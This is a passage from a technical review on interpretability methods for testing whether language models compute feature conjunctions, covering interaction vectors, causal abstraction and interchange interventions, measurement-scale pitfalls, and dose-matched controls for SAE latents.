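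The training objective can also matter. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) studies a related task in which a network must compute more ReLU functions than it has neurons. Later work showed that an earlier version, trained on squared errors, did not really compute in superposition. Training on the fourth power of the errors, which penalizes large errors more heavily, probably did produce computation in superposition. Each feature was spread over a few neurons in a binary code.

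### Representation without use

A layer may not need training to represent conjunctions. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights represents the AND of every pair of its inputs, in their stricter sense, as long as few inputs are present at once. No later layer has been trained to read these ANDs. Hänni and colleagues suggest that such unused combinations could explain Marks's XORs, and warn that some SAE latents may also stand for features the model never uses.

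*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review, raises the same objection to probes in general, that finding information in a layer doesn't show that the model uses it. Likewise, a nonzero interaction vector shows that the layer represents the combination, but the experimenter has to remove the vector to find out whether later layers use it.

Removing v from the run with both constituents leaves

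h11 − v = h10 + h01 − h00

which is the activation that a purely additive layer would have produced. Both constituents are still there. Suppose the log-probability of "warning" rises by 2 only for red triangles. If it returns to baseline after the removal, later layers relied on v. If it stays at 2, they can work out the conjunction from "red" and "triangle" separately.

The edited activation may be one that no prompt produces, so the experimenter should also subtract a random vector of the same length as a control. It is best to remove all of v, because removing only half could have no effect even if the model uses v. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small in which small changes to the activations hardly affected the output, which is weak evidence that later layers correct small errors.

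### Removing interactions from a working model

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, removed interactions in this way from models that had to combine three words. A typical prompt says that a conference is scheduled between January 13 and March 13, and that the same amount of time separates May 13 from a date the model has to complete. The answer is July. If A, B and C are the three months in order of appearance, the model has to infer the interval B − A and add it to C.

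The prompts covered all 12³ = 1,728 combinations of the three months for each of ten choices of name, event and day. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the correct month first on 62.2 percent of the prompts and in its top three on 85.4 percent. A random ranking of the months would put the correct one in the top three 25 percent of the time.

For each of the model's 32 layers, they split the activation at the last token into a mean, a term for each month, a term for each pair of months and a term for all three. The AB term, for example, is the average activation for a given A and B, minus the mean and the separate terms for A and B. If each word had two options instead of twelve, the AB term would be v/4 when both constituents are present or both are absent, and −v/4 when only one is present.

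They then either subtracted one interaction term or kept only that term and the mean, and let the rest of the model run:

| Term | Quantity it tracks | Effect of removing it | Effect of keeping only this term and the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | The interval, B − A | Largest loss of accuracy at layers 15 to 17 | Accuracy holds until about layer 17 |
| BC | C − B | Little effect | Accuracy falls sharply from about layer 15 |
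| CA | A − C | Little effect | Accuracy falls sharply from about layer 15 |
| ABC | The answer, C + B − A | Large loss of accuracy after layer 17 | Accuracy exceeds that of the unedited model after layer 17 |

The BC and CA terms both had a regular structure that tracked the difference between two months, but the model did just as well without them. In a control prompt that only listed three months and asked for the second, the pairwise terms were small but still tracked these differences. Arora and colleagues conclude that such structure can arise just because the months occur together. The ABC term was close to zero in this control and in two others.

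The researchers did not expect accuracy to rise when they kept only the ABC term. They tentatively suggest that the other interaction terms interfere with the answer in the last few layers. If so, removing an interaction could change the output even if the model does not rely on it, so it matters whether accuracy rises or falls.

Two further tests link the terms to the computation. Removing the AB term at layer 15 prevented the ABC term from appearing at layer 18, where it normally appears, so the model builds the answer from the interval. Replacing the AB component for one interval with that for a longer one moved the prediction later by the corresponding number of months, and this worked best at layers 15 to 17. AB also appeared before ABC in all seven models tested, which had 3 to 24 billion parameters, and with weekdays and musical notes in place of months.

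These interactions belong to words in a prompt and compute sums and differences of months, so they are neither ANDs nor SAE latents. The method also applies to a composite latent, but the experimenter then has to check whether the latent's direction contains v. Suppose the "red triangle" latent has an activation of 1 and a decoder direction of (d_A + d_B)/√2, while the model writes the conjunction along a separate direction, v = 0.5 d_C. Ablating the latent lowers "red" and "triangle" from 1 to 0.29 each and leaves v unchanged. Any effect on "warning" then comes from weakening "red" and "triangle", even though the model represents red triangles and the latent is active only on them.

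## Interchange interventions against a causal model with an AND

Ablating a "red triangle" latent can weaken "red" and "triangle" without affecting their conjunction. To distinguish effects on the individual features from effects on the conjunction, an experimenter can express the conjunction hypothesis as a small causal model before editing anything, then check whether the network responds to each edit as the causal model does.

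The causal model has variables A and B for the two constituents, a third variable C = A AND B, and an output that depends only on C. In the road-sign example, A is 1 if the sign is red, B is 1 if it is triangular, and the output is "warning" when C is 1.

The experimenter then aligns each variable with a part of the network. A could be the "red" direction in the residual stream at an early layer, B the "triangle" direction at the same layer, and C the composite latent's direction at a later layer. The alignment also needs a rule for converting activations to 0 or 1, such as a cutoff on the projection onto each direction.

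The theory behind such tests is called causal abstraction. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define it by comparing two routes to a result. One route is to intervene on the network and translate the outcome into the causal model's values. The other is to translate the input and the intervention first, and then run the causal model. The causal model is an abstraction of the network if both routes always agree:

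τ(L with I set to i, on input x) = H with τ(I set to i), on input τ(x)

Here L is the network, H is the causal model, I is the part of the network that the experimenter sets to the value i, and τ is the translation. Nobody can try every possible value, so experimenters rely on interchange interventions, which use only values that the variables take on real inputs.

### Swapping A, B and C

Each swap starts from a base prompt and takes the value of one or more variables from source prompts:

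| Base | Swap | A, B, C afterwards | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | A from a red circle | 1, 0, 0 | Not "warning" |
| Blue circle | A from a red circle, B from a blue triangle | 1, 1, 1 | "Warning" |
| Blue circle | C from a red triangle | 0, 0, 1 | "Warning" |
| Red triangle | C from a red circle | 1, 1, 0 | Not "warning" |

In the second row, none of the three prompts mentions a red triangle. The edit therefore cannot have copied an already computed conjunction, so later layers have to compute it from the swapped constituents. The last two rows test whether the output depends on C alone, because the value of C in those rows is inconsistent with the values of A and B.

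These swaps fail if the experimenter picks the wrong directions, even when the hypothesis is right. Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny network that computes the AND of two inputs, p and q. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden values, adds them, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. With p = 0 and q = 1 as the base and p = q = 1 as the source, swapping p should give "true". But if the experimenter assumes that the first hidden value stands for p and swaps it, the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the output stays "false". The swap fails because each hidden value mixes p and q. If the experimenter undoes the rotation before swapping and reapplies it afterward, every swap gives the predicted output.

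In a large network, the right rotation is unknown. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns it by gradient descent. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation until the swaps produce the outputs the causal model predicts.

The same tiny network also shows a weakness of the test, because the swaps match the AND model perfectly even though the network only adds its inputs. Before the cutoff at zero, its score is 1.28p + 0.60q − 1.8, which gives −1.80, −0.52, −1.20 and 0.08 in the four cells. The interaction contrast of these scores is zero, so the AND comes entirely from turning the score into "true" or "false". An experimenter who records only the final answer can't detect this, and should also record the log-probability of "warning".

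### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Researchers usually report interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the causal model's. For an AND, this accuracy can be high even if the hypothesis is badly wrong.

Suppose the base has values a and b, the source has a′ and b′, and all four are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When the source's value of A replaces the base's, the correct output is a′ AND b. A network whose output depends only on A outputs a′, which is wrong only when a′ = 1 and b = 0, so its accuracy is 75 percent. A network that always outputs 0 is wrong only when a′ = b = 1, so its accuracy is also 75 percent.

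A swap that does nothing still matches the causal model's prediction three quarters of the time, if a, b and a′ are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the network computes a real AND but the experimenter edits an irrelevant direction, the output stays at a AND b. The model predicts a′ AND b, where a′ is the value swapped in from the source input. The two differ only when b = 1 and a ≠ a′, which happens a quarter of the time.

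A natural remedy is to look only at swaps that should change the answer. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which tested networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, concentrated on such pairs to isolate the effect of the intervention. For an AND, however, this helps with some errors and hides another:

| What is really happening | Accuracy on all swaps of A | Accuracy on swaps that should change the answer |
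|---|---|---|
| AND, with the right direction | 100% | 100% |
| AND, with an irrelevant direction | 75% | 0% |
| Always "no" | 75% | 50% |
| Output depends on A alone | 75% | 100% |
| OR | 50% | 50% |

Swapping A should change the answer only when the base contains a triangle, and with a triangle present, "red" and "red AND triangle" are the same thing. Only swaps into circles can reveal that the network ignores shape. The experimenter therefore has to report the results separately for each combination of base and swapped value. These swaps distinguish the main alternatives:

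| Swap | AND | OR | Red alone | Thresholded sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red into a blue circle | Off | On | On | Off |
| Triangle into a blue circle | Off | On | Off | Off |
| Red into a blue triangle | On | On | On | On |
| Circle into a red triangle | Off | On | On | Off |
| Blue into a red triangle | Off | On | Off | Off |
| Red at double strength into a blue circle | Off | On | On | On |

Only the last row distinguishes the thresholded sum from an AND. Few source prompts will activate "red" at double strength, so the experimenter will probably have to scale the value by hand, which makes the edited activation less natural.

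*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) breaks accuracy down without choosing the cells in advance. It links two inputs if swapping a variable between them works in both directions, then looks for groups in which nearly all pairs are linked. If the network ignored shape, any two prompts about triangles would be linked for A, but no two about red circles would be, and this pattern would point to shape as the missing constituent.

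### A conjunction in Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tests a causal model with an AND on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The prompt asks Alpaca to say yes only if a price lies between two given amounts. In the causal model, A is "the price is above the lower bound", B is "the price is below the upper bound", and the answer is A AND B. The paper uses a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

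| Causal model | Highest interchange accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both bounds as variables, then AND | 0.86 |
| Only the lower bound as a variable | 0.90 |
| Midpoint of the two bounds as a variable | 0.70 |
| The whole interval as a variable | 0.72 |

Alpaca answered 85 percent of the prompts correctly, so the top two scores are about as high as they could be. The higher score for the lower bound alone is not evidence against the AND, because that causal model still checks the upper bound when it computes the output, but leaves unspecified where in Alpaca this check happens.

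Scores of 0.70 and 0.72 are poor, because always giving the most common answer scored 0.66 and DAS reached up to 0.69 on a network of the same design with random weights. At one location where the model with both bounds scored 0.83, a random rotation scored 0.53. The alignments in the random network scored zero when Wu and colleagues changed the prompts. But in Alpaca, an alignment for the lower bound learned on one price range scored 0.95 on another, and the alignment for both bounds still scored 0.83 after they added irrelevant text.

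This is good evidence for the two constituents, but weaker evidence for the AND. Wu and colleagues aligned A and B with parts of the network and left the conjunction, C, to the output, so they never swapped C. A price also can't be both too low and too high, so no prompt makes both A and B false. Swaps can create this case by combining "not above the lower bound" from one price with "not below the upper bound" from another, but the pooled accuracy does not show how Alpaca responded to it.

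### Swapping the composite while holding its constituents fixed

For a composite latent, the most informative swap changes C and leaves A and B alone. Swapping the latent's whole contribution does not do this. Suppose "red", "triangle" and the conjunction have perpendicular unit directions d_A, d_B and d_C, and the latent's decoder direction is

d = 0.6 d_A + 0.6 d_B + 0.53 d_C

Turning this latent off removes some of all three, so "warning" could become less likely under either hypothesis. The experimenter first has to remove the part of d that lies in the span of the constituents, meaning the plane of all weighted sums of d_A and d_B:

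1. Find the "red" and "triangle" directions at the layer where the latent is, and make them the columns of a matrix D.
2. Compute the remainder, d_⊥ = d − D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀd. In the example, this is 0.53 d_C.
3. Scale the remainder to length one and call it u.
4. Replace the base activation's reading along u with the source's: h_new = h + [u·(h′ − h)] u.

Since u is perpendicular to both constituents, the readings along d_A and d_B do not change. The matrix formula is needed because d_A and d_B may not be perpendicular to each other, and subtracting their projections one at a time would then give the wrong remainder. If a single direction captures only part of "red", D should include more columns for the rest.

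Suppose the activation is d_A + d_B + 0.9 d_C on a red triangle and d_A on a red circle. Swapping the reading along u from the circle into the triangle changes it from 0.9 to 0 and leaves d_A + d_B, the features for red and triangle without their conjunction. Swapping the reading from a red triangle into a blue circle adds 0.9 d_C to an activation that contains neither d_A nor d_B.

| Hypothesis | Reading along u in the four cells | Effect of the swap on "warning" |
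|---|---|---|
| Later layers use a conjunction that the latent carries | 0, 0, 0, 0.9 | Follows C, whatever A and B are |
| The latent carries a conjunction that later layers don't use | 0, 0, 0, 0.9 | None |
| The latent is a merger of A and B | No difference | None |

If the output depends directly on "red" as well as on the conjunction, removing C only partly reduces the probability of "warning".

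A null result does not show that the model lacks an AND, because a later layer may compute one, or the same layer may write one along a direction that this latent does not capture. Removing the interaction vector tests the second possibility. The experimenter should also report the length of d_⊥ before scaling. If it is 0.05, nearly all of the decoder direction lies in the plane of the constituents, and u may be mostly noise.

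The closest published precedent comes from Geiger and colleagues, who started with a composite and looked for its constituents. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" in place of "car". DAS found 256 dimensions at layer 9 that seemed to encode whether the first word implies the second, with an interchange accuracy of 100 percent. They then learned a second rotation within those dimensions and found a part that encoded only the first word's identity, with an accuracy of 98 percent. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the 256 dimensions stored the two words separately rather than the relation between them.

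A small network gave the opposite result on a different task, which was to decide whether the objects matched within both of two pairs or within neither. DAS found a variable for "the first pair matches", but trying to extract the first object's identity from that variable scored 0.51, about chance. All these accuracies were measured on the data used to fit the rotations, so the failure to decompose is more convincing than the successes. Still, the BERT result shows that a composite can pass every swap of C and yet be made up of representations of its inputs.

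### Maps that are flexible enough to fit anything

DAS uses only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without any restriction on the map, every algorithm is an abstraction of every network that solves the task, under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at each layer, every possible output has some activation that produces it. A flexible enough map can then identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and select an activation that produces that output. Such a map could find a variable for "red AND triangle" in a network that only adds the two features and applies a cutoff at the end.

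Their experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. With nonlinear maps, they reached over 80 percent interchange accuracy on small networks with random weights, and 100 percent on indirect object identification with randomly initialized Pythia language models. These networks could not do the tasks, so the accuracy came from the maps.

*Causal Abstraction*'s theory does not exclude such maps, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that, in a minimal sense, a network implements the algorithm relative to any map that gives perfect control over the network. But a good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs, and a contrived map is unlikely to do so. Sutter and colleagues' results support this point, because their nonlinear maps failed when the test prompts used names that were not in the training prompts. Linear maps also tracked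 the networks' real performance more closely during training, although Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring them for that reason.

A proposed alignment for "red triangle" should therefore work on wordings that were not used to fit it, such as "a scarlet three-sided sign". This objection applies less to the composite-swap test than to DAS, because the SAE's decoder direction is fixed before anyone measures its effect on "warning".

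### Directions that create their own pathway

Restricting the map to a single direction does not remove the problem entirely. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units: (x, 0, x)

output: 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for every input, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third passes the input on to the output. Patching along the diagonal between the first two units, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, changes the hidden units to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the output for an input of 5 without changing the third unit, because it converts a difference in the first unit into a change in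 the second.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names, once in the MLP block of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after it. The percentages show how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed, and values above 100 percent mean that the preference reversed on average:

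| Patch | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP block has 3,072 hidden values but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on later layers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the last row of this table is not a valid test. In the toy network, the third unit truly carries the signal, but removing its disconnected part also destroys 80 percent of its effect, so the same patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also point out that the MLP direction flipped only about 4 percent of the model's answers, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov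 and colleagues had anticipated this second point, arguing that several components can share one signal, so a component that removes half of the preference may matter even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

The toy calculation shows that the test can raise false alarms, but it doesn't explain why intervening on one direction in the MLP block had a large effect when replacing the whole block had no effect in the intended direction. That mismatch is the better warning sign. Both groups agree that the residual-stream direction is real, which is reassuring for latents of residual-stream SAEs.

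*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to directions that the network normally uses. Sutter and colleagues imagine adding a neuron to a language model. The neuron is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and no other part of the model reads it. Let g be this neuron's direction and n the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Patching along (g + n)/√2 from "woman" into "man" adds g + n to the activation. Because this changes n, gender appears to control whether the verb is "is" or "are", although the model never connects the two. They found such features in pretrained models on syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

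The composite-swap test could fail in the same way. If u combines a conjunction that no later component uses with a direction that promotes "warning", swapping along u will change the output as the AND model predicts. Removing the interaction vector can detect this, because it subtracts only what the layer added for red triangles. If the removal leaves "warning" unchanged but the swap along u eliminates it, the swap probably created the pathway to the output.

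## Superadditive effects that are not conjunctions

The choice of outcome measure can create an interaction even if an experimenter edits exactly the right directions. Suppose the model adds its evidence for the answer "warning", so that red and triangle each raise the log-odds by 2, where the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)) and p is the probability of that answer. If the log-odds start at −4, the four cells are −4, −2, −2 and 0, and I is zero. In probabilities, the same cells are 0.018, 0.119, 0.119 and 0.5, and I is 0.28.

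### Choosing an output scale

The same two steps have a different interaction if they start somewhere else, or if the experimenter records the logarithm of the probability:

| Outcome | Neither | Red only | Triangle only | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, starting at −4 | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Log-probability | −4.02 | −2.13 | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.46 |
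| Log-odds, starting at 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.28 |
| Log-probability | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.02 | −0.46 |

Below a probability of 0.5, each equal step in log-odds adds more probability than the one before, and above 0.5 it adds less. Log-probability nearly equals log-odds when the answer is unlikely, but it can't rise above zero, so it flattens out as the answer becomes likely and makes equal steps in log-odds look subadditive.

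Checking the single-constituent cells does not solve this problem, because the result depends on the scale. If the probability is 0.0001 with neither constituent, 0.01 with either one alone and 0.5 with both, the composite looks like a nearly perfect AND, since each constituent alone produces only 2 percent of the joint effect. In log-odds, these values are about −9.2, −4.6 and 0, so each constituent alone produces half of the joint effect.

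Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference, which equals the log-odds when only two answers are possible. They object to probability mainly because it cannot fall below zero. When they swapped the names in IOI prompts for GPT-2 small, the original answer had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a head that works against this answer could lower it by at most 0.03. The logit difference detected both known heads of this kind, but the search using probability missed one because it lowered the probability by 0.022, which was within the normal variation between heads.

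In the four-cell design, such a floor could hide a constituent that makes the answer less likely. A red circular sign prohibits something, so adding red to a circle should lower the probability of "warning". If that probability is already close to zero, the cell will seem to stay at baseline, as an AND requires.

The frequency of "warning" in answers sampled at the model's normal temperature behaves like a probability. If the model always gives its most likely answer instead, the outcome has a sharp threshold. With two possible answers, log-odds of −3, −1, −1 and 1 (for neither constituent, each alone, and both) then become 0, 0, 0 and 1, a perfect AND. Log-odds of −1, 1, 1 and 3 become 0, 1, 1 and 1, a perfect OR. In both cases, each constituent simply adds 2 to the log-odds.

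The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the output distribution has moved from the unedited one, has a different problem. Gong and colleagues show that a small change v in the logits produces a divergence of about ½vᵀFv, where the matrix F depends only on the original distribution. If two edits change the logits by v_A and v_B, and these changes add exactly, the interaction is

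I ≈ ½(v_A + v_B)ᵀF(v_A + v_B) − ½v_AᵀFv_A − ½v_BᵀFv_B = v_AᵀFv_B

The joint effect on the divergence from the unedited run exceeds the sum of the separate effects whenever the two edits push the output in similar directions. If they push it identically, the joint effect is twice that sum. The divergence is superadditive under both insertion and removal because each starts from a different unedited run. With a fixed outcome measured in the same four cells, the interaction would change sign between insertion and removal.

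Zhang and Nanda studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL by restoring several neighboring MLP layers at once and comparing the effect with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. With windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect peaked at 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. The outcome's scale may explain part of this excess, because the outcome was a probability, which curves upward when the answer starts out unlikely. But scale is probably not the whole explanation, because the joint effect was typically at least 20 percent larger than the sum across the outcomes and corruption methods they tried. They suggest that restoring a window also stops corrupted information from passing between its layers, or that the layers jointly perform a step that none can perform alone.

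### Interactions that no rescaling removes

A monotone rescaling stretches or compresses the outcome without changing the order of its values. For two constituents, some rescaling makes I zero if each constituent's effect has the same sign whether or not the other is present. If red and triangle both always raise the response, Y00 is the lowest cell and Y11 the highest, and stretching or compressing the gaps between the cells by the right amounts makes the effects add.

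If red raises the probability of "warning" for triangles and lowers it for circles, the effect of color depends on shape. This reversal remains under any rescaling that preserves the order of the probabilities. Road signs should produce this pattern, unless the probability for circles is already too close to zero to fall measurably. In this pattern, the probability for red circles is below baseline, so the response is not a true AND, but it is good evidence that the model combines the two features.

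An exact AND also stays non-additive under every rescaling, because red has no effect on circles and equal values stay equal. In practice, a cell with one constituent is never exactly at baseline, and even a small departure can allow a rescaling to make a near-AND additive, as with the probabilities 0.0001, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.5. Measuring several doses of each constituent helps, because a single rescaling would then have to remove the interaction from every set of four cells at once.

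### Sufficient-cause interaction

Epidemiologists face the same problem, because risks are probabilities. In VanderWeele and Knol's lung cancer data, smoking and asbestos together increase the risk by more than the sum of their separate increases. But smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, so both together would multiply it by 53 if the effects multiplied. The actual factor is 41, so the joint effect is smaller than expected on a multiplicative scale.

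One response is to look at individual outcomes instead of averages. A sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together guarantee the outcome. In *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*, VanderWeele (2013) says that two factors have a sufficient-cause interaction if every set of sufficient causes that could explain the outcomes includes a cause containing both factors. They have one if at least one individual would have the outcome with both factors but not with either one alone.

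Nobody can observe the same person under all four conditions, so the test has to use averages. Vanderweele and Robins (2008), in *Empirical and counterfactual conditions for sufficient cause interactions*, derived conditions that do not require either factor to have the same direction of effect in everyone. For two factors, the condition is

p11 − p10 − p01 > 0

where p11 is the share of individuals with the outcome when both factors are present, and p10 and p01 are the shares when only one is. For any individual, the outcome is either 0 or 1, so Y11 − Y10 − Y01 can be positive only if Y11 is 1 and the other two are 0. If the average is positive, at least one individual must have this pattern. The lung cancer risks meet the condition, because 0.0450 − 0.0095 − 0.0067 = 0.0288.

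If neither factor ever prevents the outcome, a positive I is enough. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* uses a version of this weaker condition for treatments that never do harm. Relying on this condition is risky for "red triangle", because red can make "warning" less likely. Another requirement is that nothing else influences both the factors and the outcome. This is easier to meet in a language model, where the experimenter sets the constituents directly.

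The stronger condition still does not show that the model computes an AND. The purely additive log-odds of −4, −2, −2 and 0 meet it, since 0.5 − 0.119 − 0.119 = 0.262. To see how, suppose the sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and answers "warning" if the number is below the model's probability. Using the same random number in all four cells gives these patterns:

| Random number | Neither | Red only | Triangle only | Both | Share of draws |
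|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.018 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8% |
| 0.018 to 0.119 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10.1% |
| 0.119 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 38.1% |
| Above 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

On 38 percent of draws, the answer is "warning" only if both constituents are present. The behavior on those draws really is an AND, but it comes from comparing a sum with a threshold. (VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes*, extend the theory to outcomes that vary by chance even for the same individual, as sampled answers do.)

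More generally, four cells are too few to identify a mechanism. *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* counts nine classes of sufficient cause that two factors can produce, but the data provide only four frequencies.

Whether the model represents a conjunction depends on where the threshold is. A neuron that adds red and triangle and then applies a threshold computes a conjunction, which later layers can use. If the contributions still add in the logits and a threshold applies only when the model chooses an answer, the model has no separate representation of the conjunction. The experimenter can look for this distinction by measuring the logit difference and the interaction vector.

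Substituting another piece of evidence can also help distinguish addition from a conjunction. Suppose the word "hazard" also raises the log-odds of "warning" by 2. If the model only adds evidence, "hazard" can replace the triangle and the answer still crosses the threshold. A conjunction that requires both red and triangle would stay off.

### Doubling one constituent

A simpler control is to add more red in place of the triangle. Pharmacologists do something similar when they study pairs of drugs. In a sham combination, they treat a single drug as if it were two and combine it with itself. If the dose-response curve is flat at low doses and then steep, one dose may do nothing while two doses cure the patient. A drug can't have synergy with itself, so a superadditive effect isn't enough to show synergy. To show it, a combination of two drugs has to do better than a larger dose of either drug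 alone.

The same can happen with activations. Let F(s) be the response to a total push of size s in one direction. Two pushes of size 1 have an interaction of F(2) − 2F(1) + F(0), which is positive whenever F is convex, meaning that its slope increases with s. A response that stays flat up to a threshold is a common special case.

For perpendicular pushes, the experimenter has to decide what counts as the same dose. Adding "red" and "triangle", each of length 1, moves the activation a distance of √2, or about 1.41, while doubling "red" moves it 2. Suppose that later layers respond only to distance, with a response of max(distance − 1.2, 0). The table compares this with a conjunction equal to the smaller of the two doses:

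| Edit | Distance | Response to distance | Response of conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Triangle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1.41 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Red at 1.41 times its strength | 1.41 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Red at double strength | 2 | 0.80 | 0 |

The first three rows show an AND under both hypotheses. Only the stronger doses of red distinguish the two hypotheses. The experimenter should repeat the control with triangle, because the response could depend more on one constituent than on the other.

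A full response to a stronger dose of red does not rule out a conjunction at normal doses, because a thresholded sum also responds to a double dose of red. No response to a stronger dose of either constituent is better evidence for a conjunction.

It is still not conclusive, because the response to a direction can level off. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding by Lindsey that ablating an SAE latent harmed a model's performance much more than doubling its activation did. Doubling a latent might therefore have little effect because the model is insensitive to increases in it. Measuring several doses, not just one and two, can show whether the response is flat.

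### Stable regions in activation space

Language models have flat responses followed by sharp changes. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations of two prompts after the first layer and moved from one to the other in 50 steps. At each step they replaced the last token's activation with the mixture and measured how far the final activation had moved.

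For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For similar prompts, such as two that differed only in whether they contained "mist" or "dust", the change was close to linear. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains large stable regions where small changes have little effect.

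The next experiment used 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, while models with random weights responded almost linearly. Editing the seventh layer of one model produced a smoother pattern, but a clear jump remained. Results were similar in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

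A threshold could easily produce a false AND. Suppose the boundary is halfway between the activations for a blue circle and a red triangle, and inserting "red" or "triangle" alone covers 40 percent of the distance between them. Neither insertion has much effect alone, but together they cross the boundary. The jump may reflect a conjunction in later layers, or just a combined change large enough to cross the boundary.

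Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how far an activation has to move before the output changes, using pairs of directions for concepts such as wealth and gender. They found each direction from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated the activations of 30 short texts toward one direction, the other, or a mixture, while keeping their length constant. For each pair, they recorded the angle at which the change near the end of the model passed a threshold. They summarized the results with the equation

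(a/a₀)^p + (b/b₀)^p = 1

Here a and b are the sizes of the push along the two perpendicular directions when the output changes, and a₀ and b₀ are the sizes needed along each direction alone. If p is 2 and the directions are equally sensitive, only the total distance matters. Random directions gave a p of about 2. Concept directions gave about 2.3 across six models, including Gemma-2-9B, and the example pair, wealth and gender, gave 2.40.

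With p = 2.3, an even mixture of the two directions has to move about 5 percent further than a push along one direction to change the output, but each component is then only 74 percent of the size it would need alone. Pushing along both directions at 80 percent of that size therefore changes the output, while pushing along either one at 80 percent does not. At this dose, wealth and gender would look like an AND, although the fitted equation has no term for their combination.

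The distance-matched control would reveal this error, because a push of the same total length along one direction would also change the output, and slightly more easily than the mixture. If later layers responded specifically to the combination, the mixture should need a shorter push than either direction alone to change the output.

### Three features that are harmless to suppress one at a time

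Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, applied similar controls to SAE latents. They chose three latents in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, labeled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer and wonder about the cosmos. The latents' decoder directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities of −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24. They subtracted a fixed multiple of these directions at every token while the model answered three introspective questions and three practical requests (a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a flat tire).

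Suppressing any one feature with a coefficient of 500 left the practical answers intact, but suppressing all three at once often ruined them. Some recipes kept their layout but were filled with invented codes, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+".

However, the joint edit also moved the activation almost twice as far, by about 955 instead of 500. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore suppressed the philosophy feature alone with a coefficient of 1,000, and did the same with 50 random directions. These edits changed the length and direction of the activation by about as much as the joint edit did. They ran comparable tests on two other models with different sets of three latents, adding the directions in Gemma-2-2B and subtracting them in Llama-3.1-8B:

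| Model and type of damage | Three features | One feature, same coefficient | One feature, similar distance | Random directions, similar distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, invented codes | 9.7% | Practical answers intact | 1.1% | 0.25% |
| Gemma, broken practical answers | 58.3% | 0% | 38.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama, broken practical answers | 20.8% | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |

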